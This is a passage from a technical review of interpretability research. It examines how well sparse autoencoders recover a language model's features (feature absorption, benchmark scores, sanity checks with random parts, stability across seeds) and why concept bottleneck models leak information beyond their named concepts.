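The original method requires knowing which parts of the model do the task and having a separate SAE for each. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) removes both requirements. It finds the relevant parts by comparing pairs of sentences that differ in one attribute. For each connection between attention heads, it multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to that activation. A large result means the connection probably carries the attribute.

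They then use SAEs trained on the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. To describe a single head's output, they select active latents whose atoms point in a similar direction to that output and refit the latents' strengths by least squares. This lets them test large public SAEs that other groups have trained.

On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, over 90% of edits made with the labelled dictionary succeeded. The SAEs, which had about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, had a much lower success rate. For SAE edits to the subject and the order, even 16 changes had no significant effect on the model's predictions.

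Venhoff and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B on continuing a repeated pattern of names. Edits using the labelled dictionary succeeded over 80% of the time, while edits using the SAEs succeeded 40% to 50% of the time with 16 changes. With only two changes, the success rate was 25% for an SAE with about 65,000 latents and around 5% for one with about 16,000. A larger dictionary helped here, unlike in the image-editing tests with CLIP, where the response to edits eventually declined as dictionary size increased. Some of the gap between the SAEs and the labelled dictionary may come from the method, since these SAEs were never trained on the outputs of individual heads.

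*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a broader benchmark, also favours supervision. It compared methods for locating known variables across four tasks and five models. SAE latents were no better than the model's ordinary neurons. Distributed alignment search performed best. It looks for directions that change the answer in the expected way when their values are swapped between inputs. This method uses both labels and the model's output, so its success doesn't show which of the two matters more.

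In a competition based on this benchmark, methods with nonlinear components brought substantial improvements (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025), so linear supervised features aren't the upper limit either.

### Do the tests favour human concepts?

An SAE might represent the task in a different but equally good way and score lower because it doesn't use the attributes that people chose. Makelov and colleagues raise this objection themselves and compare it to "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree".

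They reply that the test of sufficiency and necessity does not use the attributes, and that the control test accepts any latents that produce the right change. They also checked the attributes against the model. Describing each sentence by its first, second and third names gave poor reconstructions. Giving each name a separate feature for each position produced almost the same reconstructions as the original three attributes. Besides, people want to control things like which name the model uses, so it is reasonable to test whether an SAE lets them.

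The reply is convincing for the control test, but less so for occlusion, which depends on latents matching individual names. Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs mostly represent names with latents that each cover a small, overlapping group of names. A latent that fires equally often for three names has an F1 of 0.5 for each, which is just enough to count as a match. With four names, its F1 is 0.4, which is too low. Some of the missing subjects could be present in broader latents. However, latents for individual subjects did appear once the indirect-object features were smaller, so an SAE can learn them at this location when the competition is weaker.

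## Does better reconstruction make features easier to interpret?

Better reconstruction doesn't reliably make an SAE's features easier to interpret. An SAE reconstructs better if it is allowed to use more latents per input, has a larger dictionary, or is of a more efficient type, and the effect on interpretability depends on which of these changed.

### The sparsity-fidelity curve

Researchers usually train each type of SAE at several sparsity levels and plot reconstruction error against L0, the average number of active latents. The error falls as L0 rises, because each extra latent can capture some of what the others missed. A lower curve is better because it shows smaller errors at the same L0. Researchers can also plot how much the reconstructions worsen the model's predictions, which end-to-end training reduces directly.

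The reasoning behind this comparison is that an SAE that can use only a few latents per input should need atoms that match real features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) describes an extreme case where this fails. With an unlimited dictionary, an SAE could store every activation as its own atom and reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1. Each latent would then represent a single input rather than anything that inputs have in common. Nobody trains such an SAE, but enlarging the dictionary brings an SAE closer to this case.

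### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge an SAE's dictionary, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. A latent for mathematics, for example, might become one for algebra and one for geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, where an SAE had one latent for tokens starting with a capital "L" and another for a lowercase "l". The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement because only the capital "L" latent has to fire on "Louise", whereas separate latents for the letter and for capitalisation would both have to fire. The split does little harm, because both latents are easy to recognise and together cover the letter.

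*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose the property "starts with S" adds (1, 0) to a word's activation, and the word "short" adds (0, 1) for its own identity. Since "short" also starts with S, its activation is (1, 1). Leaving aside their own identities, other S words have the activation (1, 0). Two dictionaries with two atoms each can reconstruct all of this perfectly:

| Atoms | Latents on other S words | Latents on "short" | Active on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
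|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary is sparser, so training favors it. Its first latent looks like a "starts with S" latent, but it fires on every S word except "short", because the "short" latent also encodes the starting letter.

Absorption, unlike the combined atom in the nuisance-and-label example, doesn't take up an extra place in the dictionary, because "short" never occurs without its first letter. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one and still recovered the two unrelated features.

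They found the real "short" case in a public SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but does not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe uses for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the letter direction.

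The model also depends on that part of the atom. When the researchers asked for the first letter of "short", switching off latent 1085 damaged the answer far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent's atom, switching off the latent had no significant effect.

Someone who inspects only the strongest examples of latent 6510 would see words that begin with S and conclude that it tracks that letter. This mistake matters more for a latent meant to detect deception or bias, where a user may not know which cases it misses. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes their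 place.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but also makes latents less precise. At low L0, the best latent for a letter rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones. At high L0, it caught more right words but also fired on more wrong ones, and no setting matched the linear probes.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built *SAEBench* to find out whether SAEs with better curves also do better on other tests. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000, and scored them on eight measures. Besides reconstruction, absorption and the usual ratings by a language model, these include:

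- **Sparse probing.** The test picks the latent that best separates texts with and without a labelled concept, then measures how accurately that latent alone predicts the label.
- **RAVEL.** An edit to the latents should change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and leave others alone, such as which language people speak there.
- **Spurious correlation removal.** A classifier that should recognise professions has also learned to rely on gender. Switching off a few gender latents, usually 20, should make it better at recognising professions.
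- **Targeted probe perturbation.** Switching off the latents for one class should hurt the probe for that class and no others.

The results for Gemma 2 2B differ according to how the SAE's reconstruction changed:

| Change to the SAE | Reconstruction | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| More active latents | Better | Less absorption and better RAVEL and probe perturbation scores, but often less readable latents |
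| Larger dictionary | Better | Higher ratings from the language model, but more absorption and, for most types, worse removal of spurious correlations |
| Matryoshka instead of BatchTopK | Slightly worse | Less absorption and better scores on sparse probing, RAVEL and spurious correlations |

Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best, followed by TopK and JumpReLU, while Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven types. Yet Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at the usual sparsity levels, and they led by 30% to 40% on absorption and spurious correlations.

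The likely reason is that the first group of latents in a Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation alone. If that group contains a "starts with S" latent but no "short" latent, the error increases when the S latent does not fire on "short". The extra reconstruction terms therefore counteract the reward for absorption, but they make the full dictionary's reconstruction somewhat worse.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. Every SAE was trained on the same amount of text, so the largest ones may have needed more. Sparse probing scores were noisy and fell within a narrow range. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka advantage at removing spurious correlations disappeared, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker representations of the tested concepts. But on Gemma, the absorption and spurious correlation tests clearly separated the SAE types,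 and reconstruction didn't predict that ranking. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 for general use.

### SAEs with random parts

A ranking of SAEs is only useful if the measures reward learning real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest as usual. They made three versions:

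- **Frozen decoder.** Every atom keeps its random starting direction, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so each latent responds to a random direction. The SAE learns only its firing thresholds and its atoms.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The soft-frozen SAEs came close to ordinary ones on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B:

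| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability rating | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The completely frozen versions did worse on most measures. They explained only 58% to 60% of the variance. In causal editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder about 0.63. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an interpretability rating above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The exception was sparse probing at an L0 of 225, where the frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE at 0.70 and the frozen encoder reached 0.65.

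Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing result to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 latents will match a labelled concept by chance. The measure also leaves little room for a trained SAE to stand out. Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.65 at the same layer of Gemma just by probing single coordinates of the activation.

"Soft-frozen" atoms are also less random than the name suggests. The cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets an atom turn about 37 degrees from its random starting direction. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, so this turn can bring an atom to a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. The encoder remains free to learn when each latent should fire. Because these SAEs can learn a lot about the model, their high scores aren't evidence that SAEs learn nothing.

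The experiment shows that high scores on these four measures do not establish that an SAE has found the correct features. An SAE with every atom tied to a random direction can score 0.87 on interpretability, so a score of 0.90 is weak evidence that an ordinary SAE's atoms are features the model itself uses. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs. Other tests do separate trained SAEs from random ones, such as the edited-image test used by Klotz and colleagues, although their random SAEs had no trained parts. According to Delisle and Tan, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found further problems, including noise and measures that fail to track how well an SAE recovers known features.

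Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known features. They mixed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

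When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about two thirds of the variance. Random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in 2,304, so this test may be harder than the real problem. But TopK's result shows that it was solvable, and the other SAEs' failure did not show up in their explained variance.

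### Different seeds, different features

If reconstruction identified the model's features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B that differed only in their random starting weights and, according to Delisle and Tan, found only 30% of features in both runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features reappeared much more often in GPT-2, so instability depends on the model and the settings.

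Massive activations explain part of this instability, because an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from many different sets of atoms. Delisle and Tan looked at the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of these latents reappeared in another run. Training without the dominant direction raised that share to between 73% and 99.5%.

But across the whole dictionary, the share stayed between 44% and 68%. So massive activations explain why the most important latents were so unstable, but not why much of the dictionary still changes from run to run.

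Better reconstruction doesn't make latents more stable either. ReLU SAEs, which had the worst reconstruction in *SAEBench*, were the most consistent in Delisle and Tan's comparison. In each of the eight models tested, 95% to 100% of their 50 most important latents reappeared. For TopK SAEs, the figure was 10% or less in five of those models. The L1 penalty in ReLU SAEs worsens reconstruction but makes the latents for the dominant direction more consistent.

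### Do larger SAEs recover the common features?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more optimistic explanation for features that change with dictionary size and data. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most K of M true features, which they call *atomic*. A dictionary with fewer than M atoms can't contain them all. According to their *recovery principle*, it will still contain the most common ones if it is allowed the right number of latents per input.

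If pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain feature i, an SAE with m atoms recovers that feature whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant and T(m) adds up the shares of all features outside the m most common. A bigger dictionary has a smaller T(m), so more features pass the threshold, and those that already passed it stay. If the share of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², for example, the number of features that the theorem guarantees grows with the square root of m, so a dictionary four times as large guarantees twice as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than the theorem guarantees.

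Merging two features improves on this arrangement only until one appears without the other. Suppose trees and pavements usually appear together. One atom for "pavement with tree" saves a place in the dictionary, but a tree without a pavement then needs a second atom that subtracts the pavement. The dictionary now has two atoms anyway and uses both to describe a lone tree.

The theorem orders features by how common they are because it assumes they are similar in size. In real networks, a large feature can hide a smaller one that occurs just as often, as Makelov and colleagues found with the two names in GPT-2.

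Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. About 70% of the atoms in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match in every one of five larger SAEs. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of atoms matched. The main directions of variance depend heavily on the data, and usually none of them matched across collections. The highest match rate for these directions was 15%.

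They also found that absorption can reverse. In an SAE with 512 latents, a single latent for inputs starting with "a" fired on between 88% and 100% of those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% of the "ab" inputs, 34% of the "ap" inputs and 39% of the "as" inputs. Narrower latents fired on the others instead, and their atoms contained part of the "a" direction, as in the "short" example. At much larger sizes, the general "a" latent recovered.

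This seems to conflict with *SAEBench* and with Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in larger dictionaries. But Peng and colleagues also raised L0 from 32 to 128 as they increased dictionary size. When they gave the smaller SAEs the larger L0, the dip disappeared, so a tight limit on active latents was probably the main cause. If the limit leaves room for separate "starts with S" and "short" latents, the SAE has no need to merge them. An L1 penalty, however, rewards merging them no matter how many latents the SAE could use. The models also differ, and one vector for a whole text may be easier to break down than the activation at each word. Nobody has yet shown that the general latents return in SAEs trained on ordinary language-model activations.

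Better training may also make features more consistent. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents in one pass through the encoder, which can leave them poorly chosen even if the atoms are right. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with sparse coding. For each activation, it uses an optimisation procedure to search for the best latents given the current dictionary, then refits the sizes of the chosen latents without the L1 penalty. It updates the atoms only after this step, with an extra penalty on similar atoms that are active together.

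On artificial data with 768 dimensions, this method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings tested, with up to 12,288 features. The other SAEs got much worse as the number of features grew. Applying only the search to a trained ReLU SAE with good atoms improved both reconstruction and features: the explained variance rose from 66% to 89%, and the correlation between its latents and the true ones rose from 0.83 to 0.98. But with 12,288 features, a TopK SAE had learned the wrong atoms, and the search slightly improved its reconstruction without improving its latents.

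TopK failed this test but did almost perfectly in one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests, so artificial data doesn't give a stable ranking of SAE types. Choi and colleagues found that, on activations from two image models and two language models, sparse coding made atoms 17.6% and latents 35.9% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE types. In their artificial data, consistent dictionaries were also usually the correct ones, but a consistent feature on a real model may still be one that nobody can name.

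### Reading neurons directly

Some researchers now argue that learned dictionaries may be less necessary than the field assumed, because individual neurons are readable enough. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) presents this as a working hypothesis. It counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimates that roughly 90% of the sides in Qwen3-32B have one main job. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons from its MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one position at a time) as with SAE latents.

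In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) then tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected blocks, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where that neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

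Researchers originally trained SAEs because neurons can be polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) agree that one neuron can fire in unrelated contexts. But when they looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output each time it fires, it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Part 2* reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels.

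An explanation that uses all of a model's neurons has no reconstruction error, but a short explanation has to leave most of them out, which brings back the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this trade-off in 23 models, using the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token across all its layers and the largest needed about 286,000, which is a lot to read even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

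## Does concept supervision guarantee that a concept means what its label says?

Concept supervision does not guarantee this. Concept labels train a unit to score high when a concept is present and low when it is absent, but the score can also carry other information, which the layer that predicts the answer can use. A concept bottleneck model can therefore predict both its concepts and its answers accurately while relying on information that its explanations leave out.

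### How a concept unit can carry the species

Suppose a CBM has to distinguish two equally common bird species that both have striped wings. Its "striped wing" unit outputs 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for the other. If any score above 0.5 counts as "present", the unit is always right. But the label predictor can give the unit a large weight and put a threshold between the two scores:

p(second species) = σ( 200 · (score − 0.725) )

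Here σ is the function that maps any number to a probability. A score of 0.71 gives 5% and a score of 0.74 gives 95%, so the model identifies the species from small differences in the score for a concept that both species share. This is called leakage, and it can't be detected from the explanation "striped wing".

Joint training encourages leakage because errors in the final answer can change the concept units. If both scores start at 0.725, moving them apart to 0.71 and 0.74 raises the average concept loss by only about 0.0002 but lowers the average task loss from 0.69 to 0.05. The concept loss would need a weight λ of about 3,000 to outweigh that reduction, though strong concept supervision also pushes both scores towards 1, which limits how far apart they can be.

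In sequential training, the concept layer never learns from the species labels. But if a concept unit's predictions happen to be slightly more confident for one species, the label predictor can still learn to use the difference. Independent training avoids this by training the label predictor on true concept labels, which are always 0 or 1.

Rounding the scores also works, since 0.71 and 0.74 both become 1. However, *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports that rounding substantially lowered a plain CBM's accuracy on the bird photographs.

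When Koh and colleagues introduced CBMs, they saw no trade-off between concept accuracy and task accuracy. In 2021, two groups questioned what that concept accuracy meant, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Margeloiu and colleagues looked at which pixels influenced the concept units and found that an accurate unit can rely on features other than those that define its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores let the label predictor use information about other concepts or the answer. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed hard CBMs, which pass only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor.

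The species-wide bird labels probably contribute to the problem Margeloiu and colleagues found. If the wings are not visible in a photograph, a unit can match the label "striped wing" only by detecting the species or something correlated with it.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing a unit's score ĉ with the true concept label c. Their concepts-task leakage score is

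CTL = max( 0, [ I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) ] / H(y) )

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example with two species, the true label is the same for both and reveals nothing about the answer, while the score reveals everything, so CTL is 1. A second score, interconcept leakage, measures in the same way how much more two units reveal about each other than the true concepts do.

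High concept and task accuracy don't rule out severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on artificial images of shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on concepts and on answers. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which shouldn't hurt a model that relies on the concepts. The first model's accuracy didn't drop, but the second's was 67 percentage points below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts.

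Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was weakest on real photographs of skin lesions. CTL is therefore useful for spotting a likely shortfall, but not for predicting its size precisely.

Parisini and colleagues also found that raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and that the models often learned the task poorly when λ exceeded about 10. Units that passed on unbounded scores leaked more than units that passed on probabilities. Leaving out concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

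A label predictor that was too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Many CBMs use a linear label predictor because people can read its weights. But if the answer is "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts is present, a linear predictor can't compute it from the true concepts, so the training process trains the concept units to do part of the calculation.

Concept embedding models (CEMs) have more room for leakage because they represent each concept with a vector instead of one number. On the bird photographs, a CEM was about as accurate after up to 90% of the concepts were removed from its training, so its accuracy evidently depends little on the named concepts.

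But a low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored one trained model of each of four types. The energy-based CBM predicts the answer directly from the image, so it had a CTL of 0.002, compared with 0.052 for the plain CBM. Leakage scores are also hard to estimate reliably. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of a similar measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

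### Is the bottleneck a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the models' basic design. The concept loss requires each unit to encode its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. A unit could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

They tested this on tasks whose concepts leave out information important to the answer. In MPI3D, a collection of images of simple objects, the task was to predict the object's shape, and the concepts were other properties that barely predict it. A standard CBM still got the shape right 99.9% of the time. A CBM that passes on only yes-or-no concepts got it right 24.2% of the time, so most of the standard model's accuracy came from information outside the concepts.

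The researchers also trained classifiers to recover the object's position from the concept units. Beyond what the true concepts revealed, the units removed 28% of the uncertainty about horizontal position, which helps predict the shape. They also removed 7% of the uncertainty about vertical position, which is irrelevant to the answer. Some leakage is therefore information that remains because the training objective did not penalize keeping it.

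Their *minimal CBM* adds a penalty that pulls each unit's value z towards a fixed target:

penalty = γ · Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)², where tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent

In the striped-wing example, both species now have the same target, so any difference between their scores increases the loss. With a high γ, the units in the MPI3D model contained no measurable information about position, and accuracy on shape fell to 24.9%. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider the drop a defect, since the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. On birds, the same setting lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5% but removed only about a third of the leaked information.

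### Random concepts

A CBM can be accurate without meaningful concepts if its accuracy can come from leaked information. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) prove this in *VLG-CBM* for CBMs with a linear concept layer and a linear label predictor.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, and the right answer depends only on a. Two concept units with arbitrary weights output

u₁ = a + 2b and u₂ = 3a − b

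Someone could name these units "striped wing" and "red beak", though they track neither. The label predictor can still recover a exactly as (u₁ + 2u₂)/7. In general, with k random units reading a d-dimensional activation, the average squared error in imitating a linear classifier with weights w is at most

v · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where v is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. With at least as many units as dimensions, random concepts therefore lose nothing compared with a linear classifier on the activations themselves.

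This works only if the label predictor can combine many units. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer. At an NEC of 5, each class depends on only about five concepts, few enough for a person to check. The table shows accuracy at this setting for random concepts, LF-CBM (a label-free CBM that learns its concepts from CLIP), and their own VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to find concepts in the training images, but it searches each image only for concepts listed for that image's class.

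| Images and backbone | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

With CLIP, limiting NEC mostly works as intended, and random concepts do badly. But on bird classification with ResNet-18, random concepts beat LF-CBM by 15 points. That backbone had already learned to classify these species, so even a random direction probably separates some of them, and the label predictor can choose the few most useful of 512 random units for each class. A low NEC therefore limits leakage but doesn't rule it out, so a random baseline is still necessary.

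Limiting NEC during training also makes short explanations more faithful to the model. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in trained bird classifiers, 49% of predictions changed for LF-CBM and 81% for LaBo, another CBM based on CLIP. Only 0.12% changed for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5.

Other researchers have adopted the measure. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares models at an NEC of about 30, where random concepts can reach higher accuracy than at an NEC of 5. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) proposes a variant, NCC, that counts the concepts needed to explain each decision.

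### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A list of concepts is *incomplete* if the image contains information about the answer that the true concepts don't. Espinosa Zarlenga's example is recognising reptiles without the concept "scales". Most real lists are probably incomplete, since nobody can anticipate every property a task will need.

Designers can accept lower accuracy or add a *residual pathway*, a set of unnamed units that the label predictor reads alongside the concepts. Parisini and colleagues are stricter and would conclude that the dataset doesn't suit a concept-based model if no further concept labels are available.

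*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) compared several models on two datasets with deliberately incomplete concept sets. One kept 22 of the usual 112 bird concepts, and the other kept 9 of 85 animal concepts.

| Model | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
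| Hard CBM | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| CEM | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic CBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |

In the animal results, the incomplete concept set clearly limits accuracy. Even the true concepts give only 76.2%, so the models that exceed this must be using information beyond the concepts. The bird results are harder to interpret, because the 22 true concepts predict the species better than a standard network does. Most of the hard CBM's shortfall there seems to come from mispredicted concepts rather than from concepts missing from the set.

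A residual pathway can also carry information about the named concepts, so the label predictor may stop relying on them. When Marcou and colleagues used 500 residual units and ordinary training on the birds, correcting the concepts barely changed the model's accuracy. A radiologist who corrected "bone spur" in a model like this might see no change in the arthritis grade.

Their residual stochastic CBM addresses this in two ways. Its training includes an extra task loss, computed with all the named concepts set to their true values, which rewards the label predictor for using corrected concepts. The model also estimates how each concept and residual unit vary together for a given image. When a user corrects a concept, the residual changes too:

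new residual = old residual + (covariance / variance of the concept) · (corrected score − predicted score)

Suppose the predicted score for "hooves" is 0 with a variance of 4, and its covariance with a residual unit is 2. If the user corrects the score to 3, the residual unit's value changes from 1 to 1 + (2/4) · 3 = 2.5.

With both parts in place, the model kept responding to corrections even with 500 residual units. On the bird data, its accuracy rose above 90% when users supplied all 22 concepts, so it was combining them with information from the residual.

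The extra loss may account for most of this. Espinosa Zarlenga had already used a similar loss to make a CBM with 500 unnamed units responsive, without linking those units to the concepts. Marcou and colleagues also point out that a concept and a residual unit can vary together across images but have little covariance within a single image, in which case a correction barely changes the residual. The residual units also remain unnamed.

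### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be *benign* if it supplies information the concepts lack and leaves each concept's own information where a user can change it. His main example, a model with the same 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed units, reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

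It also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way. On average, 4.3 of each species' five largest weights were on the same concepts as in the independent CBM. Two independent CBMs trained with different random seeds shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is good evidence that the named concepts keep their role, but it doesn't show how much the 500 other units contribute together. Srivastava and colleagues' pruning test shows that looking only at the largest weights can miss much of what decides a prediction. The 26-point gain in accuracy also depends on units that nobody has named. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a model without leakage also can't fully explain an incomplete task and is much less accurate.

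The disagreement is partly about whether responding to corrections shows that a model uses concepts properly. Parisini and colleagues doubt that it does for CEMs. A CEM has two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. If training includes corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector the concept's true label selects. Correcting the concept then improves the answer partly because the selected vector contains this leaked information. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in two of five datasets.

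### Concepts labelled by other models

All of these problems can arise even when the concept labels are accurate. Many newer CBMs use labels from vision-language models (VLMs) instead of human labels, which adds another source of error. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three VLMs with human labels for the same list of concepts.

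The quality of the labels varied widely. On birds, the object detector Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall. If Debole and colleagues kept VLG-CBM's practice of searching only for concepts listed for the image's class, that would partly explain the high score. On photographs of celebrities, the best model was LLaVA, with 69% precision and 67% recall. On simple artificial images of coloured shapes, the best was CLIP, with 32% and 30%. The researchers suspect that these images were too unlike the models' training data.

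In a follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few human labels could help. Their VH-CBM starts from the activations of a pretrained image model. For each concept, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses the human labels to predict labels for images with similar activations and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They labelled 340 images in each dataset, 7% of the bird training set and 0.7% of the shapes.

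In the table, AUC is the chance that a unit gives a higher score to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Birds: answer F1 | Birds: concept AUC | Shapes: answer F1 | Shapes: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, all human labels | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LF-CBM | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
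| VH-CBM, 340 labelled images | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

LF-CBM's results on birds are a real example of the random-concept problem. Its concept units are slightly worse than guessing at predicting their concepts, yet it identifies species almost as well as a CBM trained on human labels.

VH-CBM's concepts are much better, and its confidence estimates are more accurate. Its high answer score on birds is partly due to the pretrained model, DINOv3, since the score with CLIP was 0.80. A linear probe trained on the same few labels did about as well in two of eight comparisons, so a small set of human labels may matter more than the Gaussian process. VH-CBM also passes soft scores to its label predictor, so leakage is still possible.

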